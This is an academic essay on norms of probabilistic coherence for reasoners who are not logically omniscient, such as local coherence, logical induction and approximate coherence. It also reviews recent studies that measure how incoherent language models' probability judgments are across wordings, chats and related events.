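*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. We can't work out the result of an unseen coin toss by thinking, but we can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even by calculating it. Language models can now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some can also run programs. These abilities reduce the second kind of uncertainty. A model that can run a short program will find the thousandth prime in a fraction of a second, and it then has no good reason to hold different credences in the two sentences about the safe.

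In Skipper and Bjerring's terms, one sentence *n-entails* another if a reasoner can get from the first to the second in at most n applications of its inference rules. Suppose the only rule is to infer either half of an "and" sentence. Then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 2-entails A but does not 1-entail it. Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment is not transitive, because two inferences that each take at most n steps may together take more than n. Increasing n brings more conclusions within reach, but with a sufficiently rich set of rules, some conclusions always take more than n steps.

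In propositional logic, each additional basic sentence doubles the size of the truth table, so a reasoner that checks the whole table can handle only about ten more basic sentences with a thousand times as many steps. Better algorithms can handle many much longer formulas, but if P ≠ NP, none runs in polynomial time on every formula.

In arithmetic, extra time does not remove the impossibility at all, because the proof already allowed E as much time as it wanted before giving its answer. A program that never has to give a final answer can do better. It can keep revising its credences so that they approach coherent ones in the limit. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, though, this guarantees very little at any particular time. The program could give a theorem any credence whatever until it found a proof, and only then change it to 1. Full coherence would be no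 better for someone deciding whether a computation is worth running, since a coherent reasoner is already certain of the result. (Logical induction is one attempt to require sensible credences in the meantime.)

Longer reasoning can also introduce new differences, because a model's answer can depend heavily on the reasoning before it, as Smolin and Wilder found. If a model reasons separately about two equivalent sentences, it may discover what connects them, or it may follow different lines of thought and end up with credences further apart than before. A tester would need several runs for each sentence to distinguish these possibilities.

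What a model "can" do therefore depends partly on how a researcher elicits the credence. If the researcher takes the yes/no ratio immediately after the question, the model can do only a small, fixed amount of computation. It can do much more if it reasons at length before stating a number. If the model gives different credences to the sentences about the safe, limited computation is a reasonable excuse under the first method but a poor one under the second. For the sentences about the cup and the dog, it is a poor excuse under either method.

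## Coherence norms a bounded reasoner can meet

Watson need not immediately recognize that Moriarty's sentence is a contradiction, but he should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A norm consistent with both judgments has to avoid the chain argument, which shows that if credences must agree across every obvious step, they must also agree across long proofs. Some proposals from philosophers and computer scientists restrict the norm to sentences that a reasoner is considering together, to conclusions it can reach, or to possibilities it has ruled out. Others require only that credences be close to coherent ones, or become coherent eventually.

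### Coherence among the sentences in view

Elga and Rayo describe two people doing a crossword who each need a six-letter English word ending in "MT". One fills in "dreamt" and the other is stuck, although both know the word, can spell it, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in "MT". The stuck person has the information but cannot get at it from the clue. Cases like this motivate *fragmentation*, the view that a mind holds several bodies of information, each available only under certain conditions. Elga and Rayo credit the idea to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

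They represent such a mind with an *access table*. Each row lists a kind of situation in which the person might have to make a choice, along with a credence function that satisfies the probability axioms. The stuck solver's table has a high credence in the spelling of "dreamt" in the row where someone has mentioned the word, and a low one in the row where nobody has. A person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated using the credences in the row that applies at the time.

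The norm, *local coherence*, concerns the sentences that a person is attending to in a given row. Obvious connections among those sentences have to hold in that row. For "not", "or" and "and", Elga and Rayo make this exact. If Cr is the credence function in a row where the person is attending to A and B, then:

- Cr(not-A) = 1 − Cr(A).
- Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) − Cr(A and B).
- Cr(A and B) is no higher than Cr(A) or Cr(B).

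Someone who is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" therefore must not be more confident in their conjunction than in either sentence. Someone who is attending to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" must give their conjunction the same credence in either order. But no single row has to contain every step in a long chain of reasoning, so the norm does not require logical omniscience.

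Local coherence is lenient about separate questions. Suppose a language model gives "The cup is to the right of the dog" 0.8 when it sees only that sentence, and "The dog is to the left of the cup" 0.4 when it sees only that one. These could be credences from different rows, and the norm would require them to match only in a row where the model attends to both. (The exact rules above do not cover "left" and "right", but Elga and Rayo treat knowledge of what words mean in the same way as knowledge of logic.)

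Credences in a row can satisfy the axioms and still give Moriarty's contradiction 0.2 because Elga and Rayo include situations in which words such as "and" do not have their usual meaning, and Moriarty's sentence is true in some of them. When Watson attends to "it is sunny" and "it is not windy", he rules out the situations in which "and" joins those two sentences in an unusual way. He then attends to larger parts of Moriarty's sentence one at a time, ruling out more situations at each step, until none is left in which the sentence is true. His credence is now 0, and he declines the bet.

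This makes Watson's ignorance of logic look like ignorance of English. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief depends on the whole table and the behaviour it predicts. A belief about logic or mathematics may show mainly in what someone says without being a belief about words.

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci found a case in which even local coherence is too strict a norm. A poker player is about to receive a card from a full deck, and is considering only "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". Her credences in these are 4/52 and 13/52, and her credence that the card is both is 1/52. The rule for "or" then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 that the card is an ace or a heart, although she has not considered that question. We would usually forgive her for not having done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept the criticism. They expect that a realistic account of which connections people find obvious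 would be too messy, and vary too much between people, to fit in a formula.

A table can also have too many rows. If every small difference in circumstances gets its own row, the table lists a person's reactions without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to describe a person's behaviour systematically. Without that requirement, a defender of a language model could excuse any mismatch between its answers by treating every prompt as a separate situation. Their account of reasoning also assumes perfect memory, so whatever Watson works out becomes available in every row. A language model normally can't use what it worked out in an earlier conversation unless someone stored it.

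### Conclusions within n steps

Skipper and Bjerring focus on the credences a reasoner can reach, rather than those it already has. A sentence A n-entails a sentence B if a reasoner can get from A to B in at most n applications of its inference rules. Their main result, *n-preservation*, is that if a reasoner has credence x in A, and A n-entails B, then some piece of reasoning of at most n steps will bring its credence in B to at least x. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident that it is raining may start with any credence that it is raining or snowing, but one step of reasoning can bring that credence to at least 70 per cent.

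Read as a norm, n-preservation permits any initial set of credences, but it rules out a reasoner who has n steps available and still cannot bring the second credence into line. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, describe a similar test for full beliefs. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is. If someone asks whether the streets are wet and you are competent, you can say yes at once, even if the thought had not occurred to you, because the question prompts you to draw the inference. Bjerring and Skipper don't conclude that you believed it all along, because the chain argument also applies to full beliefs.

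Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this theory covers what a reasoner can infer but leaves out what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if "ought" implies "can", limits on a reasoner's abilities at least limit what it rationally ought to do. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which inferences to draw, just as it doesn't specify which evidence to collect. That seems right for idle conclusions, but it matters whether Watson should stop and think before he bets, and n-preservation doesn't specify whether he should.

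Because their formal model uses impossible worlds, it also has the awkward feature that reasoning can raise a credence but never lower it. Reasoning adds conclusions to these worlds, but it never removes a sentence from a world or lowers a world's probability. Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.2 in Moriarty's sentence. With enough steps he can become certain that the sentence is false, yet his credence that it is true will still be at least 0.2, and at that credence the bet still looks worth £20. To turn it down, he has to discard the worlds in which he has found a contradiction.

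### Possibilities not yet ruled out

Discarding worlds is central to Ian Hacking's 1967 theory. Hacking calls a claim *personally possible* for someone who cannot rule it out with the information and reasoning ability they have. If a person has ruled out A being true without B, their credence in B must be at least as high as their credence in A. Hacking refused to require people to rule out certain simple contradictions, because he thought any such rule would lead back towards requiring omniscience. This left his theory open to Eells's objection that people who fail to notice an inconsistency would always count as rational.

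Pettigrew states the idea exactly in a norm called *Personal Probabilism*. Each world the person has not ruled out corresponds to a list, with a 1 for every sentence that is true there and a 0 for every sentence that is false. The person's credences must be a weighted average of these lists. In Pettigrew's example, someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and C is in fact the sentence "A or B".

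| What the person has worked out | Worlds left | Permitted credences in C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Any |
| C is true exactly when A or B is true | 4 | At least the credence in A and the credence in B, and at most their sum |
| In addition, A and B are never both true | 3 | Exactly the sum of the credences in A and B |

The norm becomes stricter as the person learns more logic, and for someone who had worked out every logical truth, it would be the ordinary probability axioms.

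It also constrains how credences should change when a reasoner discovers an equivalence. Suppose a reasoner gives sentence s 0.8 and sentence t 0.4, and has not noticed that they are equivalent. Let x be the weight on worlds where both are true. The weight on worlds where neither is true must then be x − 0.2, because the two credences add up to 1.2 and the weights add up to 1. On learning that s and t are equivalent, the reasoner discards the worlds where only one is true and rescales the rest. The new credence in both sentences is

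x / (2x − 0.2).

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.8 in one claim and 0.4 in another, then learns that the two are equivalent. Its earlier credence that both are true, x, can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, so after updating on the equivalence, its credence in each claim should lie between 0.67 and 1. Averaging gives the coherent credences nearest to the original two, but the average of 0.6 is outside this range.

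Dogramaci worried that a norm like this is empty, because any claim might be personally possible for someone. Pettigrew answers that each person must still be certain of whatever is true in every world they haven't ruled out, and that people can fail to do this. For example, a logic teacher may have proved a formula many times and ruled out every world where it is false, but still have a credence of 0.5 in it because of some lapse.

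That reply does not deal with people who avoid inconsistency by never thinking. For them, Pettigrew uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. Under this theorem, someone who will update by conditionalization never expects to make a worse decision by getting free information first, and expects to make a better one if the information might change their choice. If getting the information takes money or effort, including the effort of reasoning for logical information, the person should still get it whenever the expected gain outweighs that money or effort.

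In Watson's bet, his initial credence in Moriarty's sentence is 0.2, so his expected gain from betting at once is 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he first works out whether the sentence is true, he expects a 0.2 chance of gaining £95 and a 0.8 chance of declining the bet, so his expected gain is £19. Thinking first is therefore worth £4 to him, and betting without thinking is irrational if the effort would cost him less than that.

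This answers much of Eells's complaint without requiring a list of obvious truths. Seeing that "it is sunny and windy" implies "it is sunny" takes almost no effort, so a reasoner rarely has an excuse for missing it. A first-year student may reasonably be unsure of a law that a logic teacher ought to know, because checking it would take the student more effort.

But the value of thinking depends on the credences a reasoner already has. If Watson's credence in the sentence were 0.99, thinking would be worth only 5 pence to him, even though he would be much further from the truth. The norm therefore does least to correct confident mistakes, and the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated a confidence of 90 or more in most of their replies.

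Pettigrew also holds that anyone who has ruled out every world where a claim is false must realise that they have done so. The crossword example makes this doubtful, because the stuck solver has ruled out other spellings of "dreamt" but cannot use that fact.

### Distance from coherent credences

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel propose a norm that comes in degrees. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, states it as follows. Choose a measure D of how far apart two sets of credences are. The incoherence of credences c is the distance from c to the nearest coherent credences:

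I(c) = the smallest value of D(c, p) for any coherent p.

If one set of credences has a lower I than another, it is to that extent more rational. With straight-line distance, credences of 0.8 and 0.4 in equivalent sentences are 0.28 from the nearest coherent pair, and credences of 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.14 away. The norm ranks reasoners who all fall short of full coherence, without forbidding any set of credences outright.

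Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises Staffel's argument that one can always nudge incoherent credences towards coherence in a way that makes them more accurate whatever the truth is and also reduces the losses a bookmaker can guarantee. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change. Suppose someone's credences in two equivalent sentences move from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5. The Brier penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.34 if the sentences are true and from 0.80 to 0.74 if they are false, and the guaranteed loss on a pair of one-pound bets falls from 40 pence to 20.

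This shows that some moves towards coherence are improvements, but not that the more coherent of two reasoners always does better. Credences of 0.3 and 0.3 are coherent, but if the sentences are true, the penalty is 0.98, more than twice the penalty for 0.8 and 0.4.

The ranking depends on the choice of measure. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares measures based on coherent subsets of a person's credences, on betting losses and on distance. She recommends one betting measure and a corresponding distance measure.

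It also depends on which other norms apply. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, describes two ways to combine coherence with further requirements. The first measures how far a person is from satisfying each norm separately, and the second measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the norms together. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.8 in a claim, so that only answers of 0.8 and 0.8 would satisfy every norm. By the second measure, a person who answers 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.40 away, while a person who answers 0.5 both times is 0.42 away and so does slightly worse, despite being coherent.

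Babic objects that luck can reverse the ranking. He thinks that if one person is more coherent than another, and both update properly on the same evidence, the first should stay more coherent whatever the evidence turns out to be. Ordinary coherence passes this test, because coherent credences stay coherent when someone conditionalizes. Babic shows that approximate coherence can fail it. In his example, two people have credences about a coin's bias that do not add up to 1. They toss the coin once and update, and which of them is more coherent afterwards depends on how it lands.

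Equivalent sentences can produce the same effect. Suppose someone will place the cup partly according to the toss of a fair coin, and two models have these credences in the cup and dog sentences:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| After heads | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| After tails | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.40 |

Model A is more coherent than the other model before the toss, less coherent after heads, and perfectly coherent after tails, though neither model has reasoned badly about the coin.

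A defender can reply that the mismatch was already present in what model A would believe if the coin landed heads, and that the toss only revealed it. This seems a good reply to the example, and it suggests measuring incoherence over conditional credences as well. But including them makes the norm much harder to apply, because a reasoner has credences conditional on an enormous number of things. Babic also admits that it is unclear how incoherent people ought to update. He finds the argument from betting losses compelling but objects to the claim that approximate coherence measures how rational someone is.

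### Credences that no fast trader can exploit

All these norms say little about what credence to have in a claim that one cannot yet prove or refute. Logical induction says more. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Their definition has four parts:

1. A *deductive process* adds theorems to a list day by day. It could, for example, list on day n every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
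2. A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices up to that day and decides what to buy and sell. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
3. On each day, value the trader's holdings in every world that fits the theorems on the list so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.
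4. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

One trader in "Logical Induction" compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices are 0.8 and 0.4, the trader buys 0.4 of a share in the cheaper sentence and sells 0.4 of a share in the more expensive one, for a gain of 16 cents. The shares' payoffs cancel out in every world the trader has to consider, so it takes no risk. If the gap stayed the same, the trader would gain 16 cents every day without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep such a gap open forever.

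Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy this criterion. They also show that a logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges, and that the limiting credences satisfy the probability axioms, so provably equivalent sentences have the same limiting credence. Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove the individual cases. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no general proof of this exists. The claim that it does so for input n is quick to write down but may take far longer than n days to prove. A logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Similarly, if a fast program can list pairs of equivalent sentences, the gap between the inductor's credences in the two sentences of the nth pair on day n approaches 0.

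When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor's credences become sensible statistical estimates. For example, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, its credence that a given late digit is a 7 ends up at about 0.1. Personal Probabilism and n-preservation would both allow a reasoner to give that claim a credence of 0.9.

The criterion also answers Eells. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that both Hacking and Eells wanted a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, and offer logical induction as one. A trader has limited computing time, but unlike Hacking's bookmaker, it can use facts that the reasoner doesn't know. A fast program can find every sentence containing "right of" and write the matching sentence with "left of", so a logical inductor whose axioms include the meanings of those words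 cannot keep pricing the matching sentences differently.

These results hold only in the long run. The criterion allows a logical inductor to have absurd credences for the first million days, since a trader can make only a limited profit from them. No finite record of credences can therefore show that a reasoner violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has poor guarantees about how fast it improves, and does not decide what to think about next.

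### Estimates that depend on the arguments supplied

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, proposes coherence conditions for a related kind of algorithm, a hypothetical *heuristic estimator* G. G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π) of Y's value in light of those arguments. It doesn't look for arguments of its own.

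Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a reasonable estimate is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. Given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate of the sum should rise to 90.5. Given proofs for all 20 digits, the estimator should return the true sum, 78.

An estimator need not recognise that two expressions are equal. It should estimate the constant 2 as 2, but without a suitable argument its estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4. It does have to meet conditions such as these:

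- *Linearity*: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- *Respect for proofs*: given a suitable form of a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y is at least 0.

Together these imply that the estimates of X and Y must be equal once someone supplies a proof that X = Y. That proof yields proofs that X − Y and Y − X are each at least 0. Given both, the estimates of these differences must also be at least 0. By linearity one estimate is minus the other, so both are 0 and the estimates of X and Y are equal. The same argument applies to equivalent sentences if X and Y are 1 when their sentences are true and 0 when they are false.

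Christiano and colleagues add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator's best guess about what it would estimate after seeing more arguments should be its present estimate. But an algorithm could satisfy this condition by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, without being a sensible estimator in other respects. A more objective version requires errors to average out over a range of problems and to be unrelated to certain simple predictors. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that for one family of problems, computing a linear estimator of this kind is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A good estimator should meet these conditions, but there is not yet a general method for building one.

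### Tests for a language model

These norms were proposed for human thinkers or mathematical algorithms. The tests below are inferences from the norms, not procedures recommended in the original sources.

| Norm | What the tester does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Local coherence | Puts both sentences in one prompt and elicits a credence in each | The credences differ |
| n-preservation | Asks about the sentences in separate conversations, after a fixed allowance of reasoning | The credences differ although the allowance was enough to find the connection |
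| Personal Probabilism and the conditions for heuristic estimators | Adds a proof of the equivalence to each prompt | The credences still differ |
| Approximate coherence | Measures the distance from coherence over many sentences and contexts | The distance is above a limit set in advance |
| Logical induction | Lets a fast program bet against the model as it gets more computing time | The program's profits keep growing |

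To test agreement within one prompt, it is better to show the model both sentences and ask about only one in each run, because a model that has to state both numbers can copy the first. The tester also needs pairs that look similar but are not equivalent, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the right of the cup", since a model that gave equal credences to those as well would be matching words. Failure is hard to excuse here, though a sentence's presence in the prompt may not be enough to show that the model has attended to it.

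A norm that allows the model some reasoning has to specify how much. Checking that 7,919 is prime takes 23 divisions, by the primes up to 83, but showing that it is the thousandth prime also requires counting the primes below it. The number of tokens a model writes does not translate directly into a number of inference steps. One way to set the allowance is to show the model two equivalent sentences together, ask whether they are equivalent, and record how much it writes before it answers correctly. If it then gets the same allowance with only one sentence in view at a time and its credences still differ, it could have found the connection but didn't look for it. Whether it should have looked depends on the stakes, as Good's theorem implies.

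When the tester supplies a proof, any change in the model's credences might come from the extra text, so a control prompt should contain an equally long proof about something else. Another useful control is a faulty proof that two unrelated sentences are equivalent. A model that equalises its credences after reading the faulty proof has deferred to the prompt without checking the argument. If the model's credences in two sentences began at 0.8 and 0.4, and a proof that they are equivalent is its only new evidence, Pettigrew's rule for learning predicts that both credences will move to the same value, between 0.67 and 1. A model that moves both to 0.6 has become coherent, but it has not updated as someone who had taken the two sentences to be separate claims would.

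The limit in the test of distance should depend on what the credences are for. If a model's credences in two equivalent sentences differ by 0.05, anyone who bets on them can be made to lose 5 pence for every pound staked, whatever happens. That might be tolerable in a weather forecast but not in a trading system. The tester should report accuracy alongside the distance, because a model that always answers 0.5 has no incoherence. Babic's objection is a reason to repeat the measurement with different evidence in the prompt, so that the comparison between models does not depend on one lucky context.

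The betting test can only be suggestive, because no finite series of profits violates the logical induction criterion. It would still show whether a gap closes or stays open as the model reasons for longer.

A model could easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose it gives the cup and dog sentences the same credence when they appear together, but 0.8 and 0.4 when they appear separately, even after a page of reasoning. It satisfies local coherence and evidently has the information it needs to connect the sentences. A user could try asking it to rephrase each claim before answering, which would put both sentences in the context.

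## How incoherent language models' probabilities are, and what training changes

Researchers have tested the coherence of language models for several years. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgments about pairs of events violated basic identities of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Researchers have since measured how large such violations are, and a few have tried to eliminate them through training.

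### The largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee

When two equivalent sentences have credences of 0.8 and 0.4, the bets that guarantee a profit are easy to find. They are much harder to find for a dozen related claims, so Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a computer to search for them. They rely on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences in a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no combination of bets against them makes money in every outcome.

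Let p₁, …, pₙ be a model's credences in n events. List every outcome that the events can distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker picks a stake bᵢ for each event. A positive stake buys a bet on the event at the model's price, and a negative stake sells one. The bookmaker then looks for the largest t that satisfies

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

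The sum on the left is the profit in outcome j, so the bookmaker makes at least t whatever happens. Without the limit on the total staked, the bookmaker could increase any guaranteed profit indefinitely by raising the stakes. Problems of this form are *linear programs*, which standard software solves quickly if there are not too many outcomes.

For example, let z be a stock's return on the next day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. In one case a model gave credences of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. The bookmaker's best strategy is to stake a third of a unit on each event:

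| Bet | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | Any other z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "−1 to 0" at 0.4000 | +0.2000 | −0.1333 | −0.1333 |
| Buys "0 to 1" at 0.3833 | −0.1278 | +0.2056 | −0.1278 |
| Sells "−1 to 1" at 0.8167 | −0.0611 | −0.0611 | +0.2722 |
| Total (apart from rounding) | +0.0111 | +0.0111 | +0.0111 |

The largest guaranteed profit is also a distance. It equals the smallest t for which someone could make all the credences coherent without changing any of them by more than t. Here it is enough to raise the first two credences by 0.0111 and lower the third by the same amount. Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 in equivalent sentences would each have to move by 0.20, so they allow a guaranteed profit of 0.20 per unit of total stake. (The loss of 0.40 calculated earlier came from two bets of one unit each.)

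### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 cases, each one stock on one day in the second half of 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Four ranges of z (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more) combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The model gave its probability for each event in a separate session.

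The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A bookmaker betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, and a profit of at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases. The average is small, but rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of it, and randomness explains little, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average guaranteed profit was 0.199, about the same as against someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 in two equivalent sentences.

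The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216 per event. But the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). The training data for some models may have included the actual returns, so their accuracy scores are a little suspect. The coherence scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on what happened, and Andrews and Sarkar could even compute them for returns up to ten years ahead.

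Incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Some of this is automatic, because adding events to a list can raise the largest guaranteed profit but never lower it. So Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length, each with four events about a single return and four about two returns together. In one kind of list, some or all of the joint events added up to one of the single-return events. In the other, the joint events were spread out and did not add up to any of them. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked lists, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These differences are about as large as the model's average guaranteed profit on the basic questions.

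Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. The experimenters added one short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. In one of the two most harmful notes, the person gave their gut feeling as "around 70%".

That remark is not a completely fair test, though, because it gives the model different evidence in the two sessions. In one session it suggests that an event is 70 per cent likely, and in the other it suggests the same about the event's opposite. If a forecaster gave each hint a little weight, the two answers need not add up to 1. The note about coffee, or one about a phone battery at 70 per cent, gives no evidence about the event and so would not justify such a discrepancy.

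Sensible instructions could also reduce coherence. Telling the model to count the past returns in each range made it much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions, whereas giving it the counts made it more coherent.

The 14 events are all different, so this study tests whether credences in related claims are consistent with each other, but not directly whether two wordings of the same claim get the same credence.

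### The same question in other words

Matta and colleagues come closer to testing formulation invariance. They asked about 1,500 facts in two wordings each, sampled 16 answers to each wording, and recorded the share of the most common answer. The shares for the two wordings differed by 0.163 on average.

A good part of the 0.163 could be sampling noise. Two sets of 16 samples from the same distribution differ by about 0.14 on average when the true share is one half, and by about 0.08 when it is 0.9. Matta and colleagues reply that noise should shrink with more samples, whereas the spread between wordings, averaged over six models, grew from 0.44 to 0.51 when they went from 4 samples to 16. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the largest share cannot be below 0.25 with 4 samples but can fall to about 0.06 with 16, which leaves more room for wordings to differ. Sampling the answers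 to one wording twice would show how much of the difference is noise.

The measure can also understate incoherence, because it compares the model's confidence in its most probable answer under each wording, even if that answer changes. A model that was 90 per cent confident in "Fincher" under one wording and 90 per cent confident in "Tarantino" under the other would have a difference of 0.

Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning clearly fixed the incoherence. In the Llama 3 family, the average spread in probability between wordings rose from 0.25 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 in the 70-billion-parameter model, although Matta and colleagues describe the spread as rising with size in one part of the paper and falling in another. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its errors on probabilities of conjunctions by 41 per cent but left the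 spread between wordings at about 0.49.

Dragonevskiy measured the yes/no ratio, or its true/false equivalent, for the same claims posed as yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English. The average difference in credence between the two formats was about 0.30 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.04 for one with 3 billion, and 0.13 for one with 7 billion. Within a single format, the typical guaranteed profit was close to zero for the two larger models, but both were nearly certain about almost everything. A model that is certain of every answer can be coherent whether it is always right or makes the same mistakes each time.

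The 7-billion-parameter model was sometimes incoherent even on paraphrases and negations. For comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, bets on these pairs had median guaranteed profits of 0.43 and 0.48 per unit staked. The largest possible profit on such a pair is 0.5, so the model typically gave contradictory answers, both with high confidence. For capital cities, the median was 0.

Some apparent incoherence came from a fault in the procedure. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because the letter for one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted some of the answers. The mismatch between formats exposed the error, which is a good reason to compare formats as a check on the measuring method before drawing conclusions about the model.

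Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 10 methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. They checked whether confidence stays the same when the instructions are reworded slightly, whether it stays the same across equivalent answers, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. Most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on both of the first two checks. On two of the four datasets, scores on the third ranged only from 0 to 0.25.

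These results look much better than those of Matta and colleagues, but Xia and colleagues only changed phrases such as "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and never reworded the question itself. Kim and Kang made much bigger changes and found that the instructions around an answer greatly affect its token probability.

The third score matters because a method can do well on the other two by ignoring the answer. One tested method, a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer is given, was perfectly stable across equivalent answers but had no sensitivity to different ones. Xia and colleagues also simulated a method that uses only the difficulty of each question. It was almost perfectly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, yet it could not distinguish between two answers to the same question.

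### "Not X" and "Y or Z"

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested logical relations on 160 items. Each item came with three labels and a statement that exactly one applied. For instance, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. The researchers asked models separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was Y or Z.

They compared Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. For Qwen they used both the yes/no ratio and stated numbers. The credences in "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1:

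| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, yes/no ratio | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated numbers | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen tended to reject both a statement and its negation under one of the two methods, and to accept both under the other. So at least some of the incoherence comes from the method, and a study that used only one method could easily mistake that incoherence for a property of Qwen.

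Li and colleagues also asked Jev every question twice to estimate how much of the violation could come from random variation. A coherent system whose answers varied as much would have missed 1 by about 0.013, a fifth of what they found.

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so "not X" is obviously equivalent to "either Y or Z". Jev's credences in the two differed by 0.060 on average, and those from Qwen's yes/no ratio differed by 0.106. Both tended to be lower for the version with "or", whereas support theory predicts that people's credences will be higher for it. Jev did show another human pattern that the theory describes. Its credences in the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, although its credences in a label and its negation added up to much closer to 1.

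### Separate chats and one chat

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much it matters whether related questions are asked in separate chats or in one. It used 30 sets of questions about future events: ten pairs of equivalent questions, ten pairs of opposites, and ten series in which each event implied the one before it.

When the questions were asked in separate chats, nearly every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 per cent probability that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but 10 per cent when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". It gave a 35 per cent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88 per cent probability that it would not. When all the questions in a set were asked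 in one chat, Gemini violated the rules in 10 per cent of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in only one set.

The rates for separate chats are probably too high, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and sampled answers with some randomness. A model that was equally likely to answer 3 or 10 per cent would give different answers half the time when asked the same question twice.

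The questions in some pairs are also not exact equivalents or opposites. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. In one pair of supposed opposites, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla and whether he will still hold the post. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no. Such mismatches could justify a difference of 5 or 10 points, but not the 35 and 88 per cent for Taiwan.

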